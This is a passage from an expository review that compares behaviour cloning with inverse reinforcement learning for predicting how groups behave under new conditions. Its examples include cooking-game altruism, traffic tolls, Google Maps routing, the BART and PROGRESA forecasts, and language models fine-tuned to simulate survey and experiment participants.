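Suppose a dish needs an onion from one chef and a bowl from the other. Fetching either item reduces that chef's reward by 3, and the finished dish gives each chef a reward of 6. If a chef expects the partner to make the trip with probability $q$, the expected reward for making the trip is $6q-3$. With $\sigma = 1$, a noisily rational chef makes the trip 95% of the time with a partner who always goes, and 5% of the time with a partner who never goes. A policy cloned from a team with the reliable partner would keep fetching onions for the unreliable one, unless its input included how the partner had behaved.

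### When everyone's behaviour fits everyone else's

An *equilibrium* is a combination of policies, one for each person, in which nobody gains by changing only their own policy. For noisily rational people, the equivalent is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each person follows the softmax rule given how the others actually behave.

In the example, both chefs must then make the trip with the same probability $p$, where

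$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(6p-3)}}.$$

This equation has three solutions, at about 7%, 50% and 93%. The middle one is unstable, because if one chef helps slightly more often, the other has a reason to do the same, and both drift up to 93%. Two teams with identical rewards can therefore settle into opposite habits. Recordings show which habit a team has now, and a cloned policy reproduces it. But if the kitchen changes, a designer who knows every reward exactly may still be unable to predict which habit the team will settle into.

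With stakes a third as large, 50% is the only solution. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, the three-chef kitchen study described earlier, Villin and Dimitrakakis treat the noisy equilibrium as unique for given rewards. This assumption simplifies inference, but in this example it is true only when the stakes are low compared with the players' inconsistency.

### A weight on other people's rewards

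A chef who fetches the onion may want the dish, or may want the partner to have it. Villin and Dimitrakakis represent both motives by giving person $i$ in a team of $n$ the reward

$$R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $r_i$ is the person's own reward, and the altruism weight $\lambda_i$ multiplies the average reward of their teammates. A person with a weight of 0 ignores the teammates' rewards. In a pair, a chef with a weight of 1 values the partner's reward as much as their own, and a chef with a weight of −1 loses as much as the partner gains.

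If both chefs in a pair have a weight of 1, they pursue the same total and cooperate fully. If both have a weight of −1, whatever one gains the other loses. Most real teams are somewhere in between.

### Why the designer needs a second team

Suppose chef 1 leaves an onion on the bridge 73% of the time when working with chef 2, who gains 2 from having it. If the act itself is worth $u$ to chef 1, the recordings establish only that

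$$u + 2\lambda = 1.$$

Chef 1 may enjoy giving and not care about chef 2 ($u=1$, $\lambda=0$), or may dislike the trip but care about chef 2 a great deal ($u=-1$, $\lambda=1$). Pairing chef 1 with chef 3, who has no use for onions, distinguishes the two motives, just as the broken bridge did. Chef 1 will still share 73% of the time if the motive was enjoyment of giving, but only 27% of the time if it was concern for chef 2.

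This assumes that the designer already knows each partner's rewards. In practice, the designer also has to infer those rewards from the partners' behaviour, which depends on their own altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the problem can still be solved.

Suppose first that the designer knows every altruism weight. Recordings of one team then determine each person's own reward only up to potential shaping, as for a single person. The dynamics in the shaping formula now include the teammates' policies, so seeing a person with teammates who behave differently narrows down the reward in the same way as seeing them in a second layout. If a person gives no weight to others' rewards, seeing them in two sufficiently different teams determines their own reward up to a constant. For anyone else, some ambiguity remains, because a higher own reward in some state could be offset by lower rewards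 for the teammates. To remove it, the designer must see every person in two teams, which can be done by recording three chefs in all three possible pairs.

The same recordings also determine the altruism weights if they are unknown, because only the true weights fit all the teams. If the designer sets chef 1's weight too high, lowering chef 1's own reward could hide the mistake in one team, but the correction needed depends on what the partner gets, so it would be wrong in the other team. Scaling down the partners' rewards could also hide the mistake, but those rewards must also explain the partners' own behaviour, and the smaller ones would not.

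The proof requires the teammates' behaviour to differ enough between teams. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that this is hard to check when people choose imperfectly or the designer doesn't know how inconsistent they are.

### Learning kindness from unkind chefs

The paper's main algorithm first estimates a range of plausible policies for each team, which is close to supervised imitation. It then looks for values of the agents' own rewards and altruism weights that make each policy nearly a noisily rational response to the teammates' policies, across all teams at once. This avoids computing an equilibrium for every candidate reward.

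In the kitchen experiment, simulated chefs work in pairs. Chef 1 gets a reward for delivering soup, chef 3 for cooking it, and chef 2 for both. They can pass each other ingredients or get in the way, for example by blocking the pot. Every chef's altruism weight was between −0.25 and 0, so none was altruistic and some were slightly spiteful.

The researchers then replaced one chef in the pair of chefs 1 and 2 with an AI agent. They varied the agent's altruism weight from −8 to 8 and had it plan using the inferred rewards. The remaining chef adapted to the agent and pursued only their own reward.

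Policy error is the divergence from the reference agent, which has the true rewards and the same altruism weight. Partner-value error is the difference between the remaining chef's expected reward and what it would have been with the reference agent. Both are scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Policy error | Partner-value error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New method, recordings of all three pairs | 0.082 | 0.025 |
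| New method, recordings of one pair | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Rival IRL method, recordings of one pair | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Supervised imitation | 0.188 | 0.548 |

The improvement came from the varied pairs. With the same number of demonstrations but only one pair, the new method's policy error was four times as large and its partner-value error thirteen times as large. The one-pair version also matched the reference agent's actions less closely than the rival method or the cloned policy did.

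The rival IRL method, multi-agent marginal Q-learning, also had a higher policy error than cloning, even though the researchers gave it a measure of how inconsistent the chefs were. Raising its altruism weight did not make the partner better off and sometimes made the partner worse off, which can happen when an agent is wrong about what its partner wants.

Cloning had a low policy error but the highest partner-value error. This is possible because policy error averages over many states, while a partner's success may depend on a few of them, such as those where someone is standing in front of the pot.

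The comparison also puts cloning at a disadvantage, because a cloned policy has no altruism weight to change. It keeps acting like a slightly antisocial chef whether the reference agent is devoted to its partner or hostile. The results show that a well-identified reward can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but not which method would better reproduce the three chefs' original behaviour.

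A second set of tests used randomly generated games, with teams of three drawn from four agents. The new method's error in the altruism weights was 0.024 with varied teams and 0.352 with one team. A much slower method, which computes the full equilibrium for each candidate reward, had errors of 0.040 and 0.059 respectively. Its error rose only slightly with one team, perhaps because the prior made up for some of the missing evidence. In a separate test, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that estimates of the agents' own rewards were no better than guesses when the prior made almost every reward equally plausible.

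### What changes with real partners

The study used only simulated chefs, which followed the noisy equilibrium rule and knew one another's goals. Real teammates have to work out one another's goals, and their behaviour changes as they learn. Villin and Dimitrakakis also say it is unclear whether their measure of near-rational behaviour captures human irrationality.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that a person's altruism weight is the same with every partner. Suppose chef 1 may care about chef 2 and chef 3 to different degrees, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, and chef 3 also gains 2 from an onion. If chef 1 shares 73% of the time with chef 2 and 27% with chef 3, the designer has

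$$u + 2\lambda_2 = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad u + 2\lambda_3 = -1.$$

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so chef 1 may either care about chef 2 and be indifferent to chef 3, or be indifferent to chef 2 and dislike chef 3. The two cases imply different behaviour with a third partner whom chef 1 neither likes nor dislikes.

People treat partners differently, and they return favours. In the onion study, participants who had just received help roughly doubled their own sharing, which a fixed altruism weight doesn't explain. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest letting altruism depend on the history of play. The recordings would then have to include varied histories as well as varied partners.

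How the teams formed matters too. Villin and Dimitrakakis note that recordings of several teams often arise naturally, as they would from a restaurant's shift rota. But if friends ask to work together, it is hard to tell whether a chef's behaviour depends on who the partner is or on how much the chef likes them. Assigning partners at random would avoid this.

### From a few partners to a crowd

Modelling each person separately becomes impossible as the group grows. The simulated kitchen had 3,420 states, the most the researchers' processor could hold in memory. A hundred drivers, each on one of ten roads, can be arranged in $10^{100}$ ways.

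*Mean-field games* avoid this by replacing all the other people with their distribution $\mu$, where $\mu(s)$ is the share of the population in state $s$. A driver then responds to how busy each road is, not to particular drivers. As Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, explain, an equilibrium is now a pair made up of a policy and a distribution. The policy must be best for a person facing that distribution, and the distribution must be the one that results when everybody follows the policy:

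$$\mu(s') = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a,\mu).$$

The dynamics $p$ now depend on $\mu$, because a car moves more slowly on a crowded road.

To infer a reward, a designer first estimates the distribution $\mu$ from how often the recorded people were in each state. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, hold $\mu$ fixed and look for a reward under which one person's recorded behaviour is a good response to it. This step is much like ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The important difference is that, to predict behaviour, the designer has to find a new policy and a new distribution that fit each other.

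### A toll on a busy road

Suppose drivers choose between a motorway, which takes $10+20x$ minutes when a share $x$ of them use it, and a back road that always takes 20 minutes. Each minute of travel lowers a driver's utility by 0.2, and nothing else affects it. At equilibrium, half the drivers take the motorway and both roads take 20 minutes.

The city then introduces a motorway toll that costs each driver 1 unit of reward. A policy cloned from the old traffic still predicts 50%. A planner with the right reward, but with traffic held at its old level, predicts 27%. If so few drivers used the motorway, however, it would take only about 15 minutes and attract some of them back. The share has to satisfy

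$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-4x)}},$$

which gives 38%. The prediction for one person therefore overstates the effect of the toll on the population by almost twice, even though the inferred reward is exactly right.

Finding the equilibrium isn't always easy. If all drivers respond each day to the previous day's traffic, the motorway's share goes from 50% to 27%, then 48%, then 28%, and only slowly settles at 38%. In other games the process may not settle, or there may be several equilibria, as with the two chefs.

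Tran and colleagues reach the same conclusion about transport policy in general. Predicting how one traveller behaves in fixed traffic isn't enough to establish the effect of a toll or a road closure, so the designer must recompute every traveller's policy and the state of the network. They recommend mean-field or traffic-assignment models for anonymous crowds, and game-theoretic models with individually identified players for households and fleets.

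The designer can also use a cloned policy in this calculation instead of an IRL agent. If the policy takes travel times as an input, and those times have varied from day to day, it can learn how drivers respond to them. The designer can then run the policy, update the travel times and repeat until the times stop changing. This could predict the effect of widening the motorway without inferring a reward. To predict the effect of a toll, the designer would also need data on past tolls or another way to convert money into minutes.

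### Whose reward explains the traffic?

Some early work treated the whole population as one decision-maker pursuing the average reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that this approach can infer the wrong reward unless people fully cooperate.

In the two-road example, suppose for simplicity that drivers always take the faster road, so half of them still use the motorway before the toll. The average trip takes 20 minutes. If only a quarter used the motorway, the average would fall to 18.75 minutes, but each driver on the back road could then save 5 minutes by switching. If the designer assumes that the drivers are cooperating to keep the average trip short, the model will infer that they enjoy motorway driving enough to give up 10 minutes for it.

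Suppose an improvement cuts the back-road trip to 15 minutes. Drivers who want the faster trip will switch to the back road until only 25% remain on the motorway. The cooperative model predicts 37.5% because it includes a preference for motorways that drivers don't have.

Chen and colleagues instead infer the reward from individual behaviour, given what the population is doing. In simulated games without full cooperation, their method recovered rewards more accurately than the population-level method and coped better with changed dynamics. The cooperative model is the right choice when the members of a population share a goal. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise*, Cao, Li and Wang (2026) infer the cost that such a population is minimising, and show that even in this case different cost functions can explain the same behaviour.

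Like ordinary IRL, mean-field IRL has trouble separating possible motives when all the data come from a single set of conditions. If drivers dislike crowding as well as delays, and every recording comes from equally heavy traffic, a designer can't tell whether they dislike the crowding or the motorway itself. Recordings from quiet hours would help, provided the same kinds of drivers are on the road then.

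The basic model also treats people as interchangeable. Anahtarci and colleagues use route choice as their main example because drivers weigh time, fuel, tolls, familiarity and risk differently, yet their method infers one reward for everybody. Like the pooled reward for keen and reluctant sharers, that reward can overstate how many drivers would change route in response to a moderate toll.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations. In a simulated traffic game where drivers' preferences reverse in some states, Anahtarci and colleagues reduced the error in the recovered policy more than tenfold by replacing a weighted-sum reward with a more flexible one of similar size. Alkır and colleagues closely matched behaviour in simulations of malware spread and consumer choice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*,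 handled imperfect demonstrations. In all three studies, the simulated population followed an equilibrium rule, whereas real drivers may still be adjusting to recent changes such as roadworks. Tran and colleagues found little evidence from real transport networks on how well learned models predict behaviour when congestion responds to people's choices.

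## Which approach has predicted real populations better in new conditions?

The evidence from real populations slightly favours IRL. In the one direct comparison described here, IRL predicted taxi routes to new destinations better than a cloned policy when recordings were scarce, and about equally well when they were plentiful. Models that infer preferences have also forecast fairly well how people would respond to a new railway and a new school subsidy, but nobody compared them with a cloned policy.

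### Three kinds of test

A *held-out test* checks whether the agent predicts recordings kept out of its training data, which measures prediction under the recorded conditions. A *transfer test* uses a different place or population, such as the drivers of another city. An *intervention test* checks predictions after conditions change. For example, the agent might have to predict traffic after a city introduces a toll, using data collected before the toll. Tran and colleagues say researchers should make this prediction without refitting the model to any data from after the change.

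An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Lucas made a similar argument about economic forecasts. In the earlier motorway example, the policy cloned from traffic before the toll would predict held-out trips well but get the traffic after the toll wrong.

Even a held-out test can be easier than it looks if researchers divide trips at random, because Monday's commute may be in the training data and Tuesday's identical commute in the test data. Tran and colleagues recommend holding out whole destinations, travellers or road networks instead. They also recommend giving competing models the same information, because a neural network given a driver's history should outperform a simple choice model without it.

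### Google's route planner

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred a reward function from 110 million trips by Google Maps users. They believe theirs is the largest published real-world study of IRL. The road network had about 200 million states, and the inputs to the reward included each road segment's predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type. As in the Pittsburgh taxi study, a planner then uses the reward to find a route to any destination.

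The researchers tested the method on 10 million held-out trips. They took the training and test trips from the same two weeks and split them by date. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's entire route, which averaged about 100 segments for cars.

| How the route was chosen | Cars, nine cities | Two-wheelers, nine cities | Cars, worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
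| Fastest route, with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| IRL, reward based on road features | 46.3% | 50.0% | Not tested |
| IRL, with an extra number for each road segment | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

The paper reports a 16–24% relative improvement in route quality over the fastest route with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. In absolute terms, exact matches rose by about 7 percentage points for cars worldwide and 11 points for two-wheelers. The two-wheeler figure covers only the nine cities because Google had no worldwide data for them.

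More than half of the gain for cars in the nine cities came from giving each road segment its own adjustable number. Some of these numbers correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so IRL gave that segment a large positive reward. The reward helps predict routes in Nottingham, but it isn't a preference, and it doesn't help with a road that nobody has driven on. The best-performing reward function therefore partly records what people did on particular roads, much as a cloned policy does.

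Barnes and colleagues also ran a small transfer test. They had trained a separate reward function for each region, and one region's function predicted routes less well when applied to another. They attribute the drop to local preferences, although features missing from the reward could have the same effect. They rejected the idea of training in one small region and using the result worldwide.

The results are weaker evidence about whether the model reproduces a group's mix of routes. Exact matches depend only on the route the model rates most likely, which is what a navigation app needs. Log loss measures the mix better because it also depends on the probabilities of less popular routes. When the reward was a weighted sum, adding a number for each segment raised exact matches from 45.5% to 49.3%, but log loss worsened from 3.9 to 26.7 because the model gave many real trips a probability near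 zero. Combining the extra numbers with a neural network avoided this problem in the nine cities, where log loss was 2.9.

The result is also hard to treat as a record of drivers' preferences, because everyone in the data was using Google's navigation and many were presumably following its suggestions. Tran and colleagues similarly argue that routes a platform has selected need not reveal what the population prefers.

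The study had no cloning baseline, so it doesn't show which method would have predicted the routes better. There were good engineering reasons for choosing IRL, though. Barnes and colleagues explain that a policy has to take the destination into account, because the correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. A policy stored as a simple table therefore needs a number for every combination of road, turn and destination, while a reward table needs one only for each road and turn. They can also calculate the rewards once, store them and use a fast search to answer each request, whereas a cloned policy would have to run at every step of every route.

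### New destinations in Shanghai

Zhao and Liang (2022) included a cloned policy in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*. They used 24,470 taxi trips from six days in 2015, in a part of Shanghai with 712 road links. They left out trips of fewer than 15 links because about 80% of those followed the shortest path.

The study compared cloning, GAIL and adversarial IRL, using the same kind of neural network for each policy. Every policy received information about the destination, such as the shortest distance to it and the number of turns on the way. The study also tested older route-choice models, including recursive logit. In the ordinary held-out test, all three neural methods beat these older models, and IRL did best on every measure. In predictions of how much traffic each road would carry, cloning came a close second.

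They then held out whole destinations, so no training trip ended where a test trip did. With 100 or 1,000 training trips, the cloned policy did much worse than the other models, except that GAIL also did poorly with 100. IRL beat the older models with 100 trips and improved with 1,000. With 10,000 trips, cloning and IRL performed similarly.

This is evidence for IRL, but its advantage didn't come from replanning. The IRL agent predicted routes with a policy network it had already trained, instead of computing a new plan for each destination. Its training included simulated trips between randomly chosen places, which could include journeys that no recorded taxi had made, while the cloned policy learned only from the recorded decisions. With enough recordings, training on simulated trips made little difference.

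An ordinary shortest-path program also gave both methods the distance and turns to the destination. When Zhao and Liang removed these inputs from the IRL model, its routes often went in circles, and its average error rose from 0.23 to 0.83 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst score. A cloned policy can therefore handle a new destination if its inputs describe how to get there, just as it could handle a new fee if the fee was one of its inputs.

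IRL needed less data than the cloned policy but more computing time. With 100 trips, fitting the IRL model took about 100 minutes, compared with two minutes for the cloned policy. With 10,000 trips, the IRL model took about five hours and the cloned policy about three.

Zhao and Liang also closed one link on the map and used each model to predict how drivers would respond. The IRL model's prediction looked sensible, but the real road never closed, so they had no behaviour to compare it with. Most research in this area also lacks such a comparison. Tran and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, concluded that evidence is limited both for responses to real interventions and for transfer between road networks. They found stronger evidence for other abilities, such as planning on very large networks and filling in incomplete routes. They also caution that predicting trips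 to new destinations does not show that a reward would stay the same in another city or under another transport policy.

### From one sample of people to another

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer more systematically, using 44 samples of people from 14 experimental papers on gambling choices. Participants had stated what guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a lottery ticket, such as a 50% chance of $10. The researchers fitted each model to one sample and used it to predict the answers in another.

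They call the model's average error on the new sample its *transfer error*. This is hard to compare across samples, because some people's answers are less predictable than others'. The researchers therefore also divide it by the smallest error that any of their methods achieves when fitted to the new sample itself:

$$\text{normalised transfer error} = \frac{\text{error on sample } B \text{ after fitting to sample } A}{\text{smallest error on } B \text{ after fitting to } B}.$$

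If a model is off by $6 on average and the best fit is off by $3, the normalised error is 2. A value of 1 would mean that using the other sample added no error.

Two of the models came from economics. *Expected utility* multiplies the value of each prize by its probability, and has one adjustable number for how cautious people are. *Cumulative prospect theory* has four, which also allow people to distort probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. The other two methods, a random forest and a kernel regression, are "black boxes" that look for patterns without any theory of how people value lotteries. (A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.)

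Within a single sample, both black-box models predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 cases, but the advantage was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's error was 1.21 times the random forest's.

The economic models were more reliable between samples. The table shows the range of normalised errors, excluding the best and worst 5% of results.

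| Model | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

If a new pair of samples resembles these, each range has at least an 81% chance of containing its result. Both methods did equally well when transfer was easy, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse. Fitting the models to three samples instead of one reduced the gap. Tuning the black boxes to predict better within a sample made them transfer worse than leaving them at their default settings. A designer who relies on held-out tests alone could therefore choose the wrong model.

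The black boxes had predicted poorly because the lotteries were new, not because the models had learned quirks of one group of people. Andrews and colleagues checked this using 30 samples from different countries in which almost everyone had seen the same 27 lotteries. The ranges of transfer error for the economic models and the black boxes were then nearly identical.

A simplified version of an example from the paper shows why. Suppose people value a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $10 at $3, and this is all the data we have. Expected utility can fit this answer exactly, and so can a decision tree that always predicts $3. For a new ticket that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, expected utility predicts a value just under $11, because the ticket always pays at least $10. The tree still predicts $3. But if we offer the original ticket to a group that is more willing to take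 risks and values it at $4, both models are wrong by $1.

A theory of choice can help predict how the same people will behave in a new situation, but not how another group's preferences differ from theirs. A reward inferred from one culture's play in the onion kitchen therefore has no obvious advantage over a cloned policy for predicting how another culture will play in the same kitchen.

This study compared structured models with flexible ones, which is not quite the same as comparing IRL with cloning. The economic models infer something like a reward, and the black-box models map situations directly to responses, but nobody in these experiments had to plan several steps ahead. The economic models benefited from being able to fit only a narrow, well-chosen range of behaviour. An IRL model with a separate parameter for every road segment has much less of this advantage. Cloning might gain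 some of it if the designer restricted the policies it could learn, for example by requiring that people never share more when sharing costs more.

### A railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden forecast how many people would commute on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new electric railway around San Francisco. He used a random-utility model, the one-step counterpart of dynamic discrete choice, in which commuters weigh features such as travel time and cost. Once he had estimated how much commuters cared about these features, he could use the model to predict demand for a train that nobody had yet taken.

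McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. McFadden's article in ACCESS Magazine (2002) gives the predicted and actual shares of journeys to work:

| Way of travelling to work | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

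The model forecast BART use almost exactly but did less well on existing ways of travelling. It underestimated the share of people driving alone by about 4 percentage points and overestimated bus journeys by roughly a fifth. Given errors of that size, some of the accuracy for BART was probably luck.

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of journeys to work. McFadden says the forecast was loosely based on a gravity model, which estimates travel between two areas from their size and the distance between them, and that enthusiasm for the project pushed it up. Another article in ACCESS Magazine reports that BART's own forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about twice the actual 131,400.

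McFadden's model clearly beat the official forecast, but that result doesn't show how it compares with imitation. A policy cloned from journeys before BART opened would have predicted no BART passengers, because taking BART would not have been among its possible actions. To improve the prediction, the designer would have had to represent the train using features already in the policy, such as time and cost, and assume that people would respond to these as they did for buses and cars. McFadden's model is structural largely because it makes the same assumption.

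We also can't judge from one success how often such forecasts work. According to the second article, few later ridership forecasts for railways in other cities came close to the actual numbers, even though McFadden's models were available by then. The article doesn't establish how many of those forecasters used them. Andrews and colleagues note that their method could put a range on the likely error of such forecasts, but it would need many pairs of data from before and after a change. Well-known successes would not be enough, because failed forecasts are less likely to become well known.

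### A school subsidy predicted from wages

San Francisco had no comparison group of commuters without a railway, so other changes between 1973 and 1975, such as the sharp rise in petrol prices, could have affected the result. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) used one to test a model of how parents decide whether to have more children and whether to send them to school. The experiment randomly assigned PROGRESA, a programme that paid families when their children attended school.

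The researchers fitted the model only to families who had never received the subsidy for attending school, including some who would receive it later. The wages these families' children could earn varied. Families give up that wage when they send a child to school, so comparing attendance at different wages gives evidence of how they respond to the cost of schooling.

Suppose a child could earn 200 pesos a month, and the programme offers 50 pesos for going to school. Sending the child to school now costs the family 150 pesos in lost income, as it would cost an unsubsidised family whose child could earn 150. If 60% of children attend school where the wage is 200 and 70% attend where it is 150, a first guess is that the subsidy will raise attendance from 60% to 70%.

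The family with the subsidy is 50 pesos better off than the other, whether the two families' children both work or both go to school. A model that includes family income can allow for this difference, but it still has to make an assumption about whether parents treat a peso tied to school attendance like any other peso. They might value it more if it pays for books and shoes that the child needs for school. Data from families without a subsidy can't show whether they do.

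Todd and Wolpin report that the model's predictions "track the experimental results". This is stronger evidence than a good fit to held-out families, because the model had to predict the response to a payment absent from its data. They also used the model to forecast the programme's effects after the experiment ended and to evaluate other subsidies. Those predictions could not be checked against the experiment, and they depend more heavily on how the model represents parents' planning.

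A cloned policy that took the child's wage and the family's income as inputs might have predicted the short-run effect about as well. The designer would have had to enter the subsidy as a cut in the wage and an equal rise in income, which assumes that parents see it that way. To predict the long-run effects, the designer would also have had to simulate years of each family's decisions about children and schooling, using a policy learned from parents who expected no subsidy in any of those years.

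## Does the contrast hold for language models that simulate groups?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Researchers now use these models to stand in for survey respondents, shoppers and participants in experiments. The contrast between copying and inferring still applies, but nearly all the evidence concerns copying. Language models fine-tuned on human responses have generalised to new surveys and experiments better than results from simpler cloned policies would suggest. None of the studies below compares them with an agent that infers what a group wants.

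### A policy whose input is a description

Sun and van der Schaar treat writing as a decision problem. The state is the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics add that token to the text. Everything but the reward function is known. Training a model to predict the next token is supervised imitation with log loss. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage, uses this method to imitate the writers of an enormous collection of text. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the model on a smaller set of examples.

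These dynamics never change, so a new condition is given to the model as new text. If the bridge moves, the designer describes the new kitchen in the *prompt*, the text that the model continues. The cloned policy described earlier could respond to a new fee because the fee was one of its inputs and had varied in the data. A language model can take as input any condition that a designer can put into words, and its pretraining text describes people in a wide range of circumstances.

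The simplest way to simulate a group is to describe it in the prompt and ask the model to respond as a member would, but this works unevenly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), whose literature review covers economic games, reports that prompted models often reproduce the overall spread of human choices. It also describes results that change with the prompt, models that cooperate more than people do, and more capable models that tend to be more deterministic. If a model always gives the same answer, it can't reproduce the behaviour of a group that shares one time in five.

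### Learning from survey answers

Fine-tuning on the group's own responses does better. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset built from American opinion surveys. Each training example pairs a question and a description of a group, such as people living in the South, with the share of that group choosing each answer. Training minimises the divergence between the real and predicted shares, so this is supervised imitation.

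The training set covered 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center and 22 groups. The researchers tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other survey rounds and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They compared predictions with real results using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one into the other. The table gives this distance for their largest model, Llama-3-70B.

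| Prediction | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst of three prompts describing the group | 0.209 | 0.247 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best of three prompts describing the group | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

One way of describing the group gave worse predictions than ignoring the group. Fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap between the best prompt and the resampled respondents on the Pew questions, and about half of it on the other survey.

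Fine-tuning also helped with groups missing from the training data. For a smaller model, it closed an average of 47% of the gap for the 22 training groups and 43% for unseen ones. The training data included only two of six education levels, yet the fine-tuned model's answers differed across all six in roughly the way people's did. The model's answers did not show this pattern before fine-tuning.

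An unseen group here may still overlap with the training groups. For example, Americans under 30 were not a training group, but they also belong to regions, parties and income brackets that may have been. We can therefore infer little from the result about a culture that the data leave out. Suh and colleagues list combinations of identities and changes of opinion over time as open questions. Respondents also give up almost nothing by answering a survey, so these tests don't show how a group would respond to a fee.

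### Centaur and the magic carpets

Experiments with choices and payoffs resemble the kitchen more closely. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to predict each choice people made in 160 psychology experiments. The training data were text transcripts of the experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Training minimized log loss on the human choices alone, so Centaur is a cloned policy.

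The researchers compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with specialised models from cognitive science. The percentages below are the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made, calculated from the model's average log loss.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
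| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

The second row is the most relevant to whether a lesson learned with onions applies to money. In the training version of this task, people chose spaceships to look for treasure on other planets. The test version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same decision structure. Centaur predicted people's choices in the test version better than a specialised model that combined planning towards rewards with learning from past results.

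The third row shows an easier kind of transfer. The training data included slot-machine experiments with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. This resembles predicting the effect of a 2-point fee from recordings with fees of 1 and 3. Predictions for logical reasoning, which was new to the fine-tuning data, improved but stayed weak.

These results contrast with those of the lottery study, in which theory-based models transferred to new gambles more reliably than black boxes. This is probably because those black boxes learned from a few samples of numbers, while Centaur had both pretraining and many different experiments. Centaur outperformed the specialised models, but this doesn't show that it would outperform IRL. The experimenters had told participants what earned points, so nobody had to infer a reward, and the test didn't measure hidden motives such as a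 wish to help.

Centaur can also reproduce differences between people. When Binz and colleagues had it complete a task on its own, some runs resembled people who plan ahead, some resembled people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and others mixed the two. Its input includes the earlier choices in the run, which lets it keep to one style, like the policy that had a record of whether a player had shared before. But the dataset has no systematic information on age, personality or social position, and its participants are mostly from Western, educated and rich populations, so a designer who wanted separate agents for two cultures would need new data.

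Most criticism of Centaur concerns what it is supposed to explain. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that Binz and colleagues had softened an early claim to have built the first unified model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating replicated behaviour as a sign that the model shares people's mental mechanisms. The published Centaur paper leaves turning the predictive model into a theory to future research, which concedes part of the point. The objection hardly matters for simulating a group under recorded conditions, but it matters more when a change, such as the broken bridge, makes two mechanisms that used to produce the same choices produce different ones.

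### When reinforcement learning is still imitation

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces. When the score measures how closely the output matches a recorded human action, the method is still imitation. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer infers the score from people's behaviour instead of choosing it.

Paying for agreement can even make a worse copy of a group than supervised imitation does. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches that of a randomly chosen recorded player, and the group shares 20% of the time. An agent that shares with probability $p$ earns on average

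$$0.2p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.6p.$$

This is highest at $p = 0$, so the agent learns never to share.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) faced a version of this problem in *Shop-R1*, which uses 52,137 recorded sessions from an online shop. Their model is given the pages a customer has visited and predicts the next action, which is a click, a search or the end of the session. They expected a model rewarded for correct actions to end sessions too often, because that is the easiest action to get right. They therefore gave partial credit for the right type of action and much larger rewards for the exact button or search text. The table shows how often a model with 3 billion parameters predicted the action exactly.

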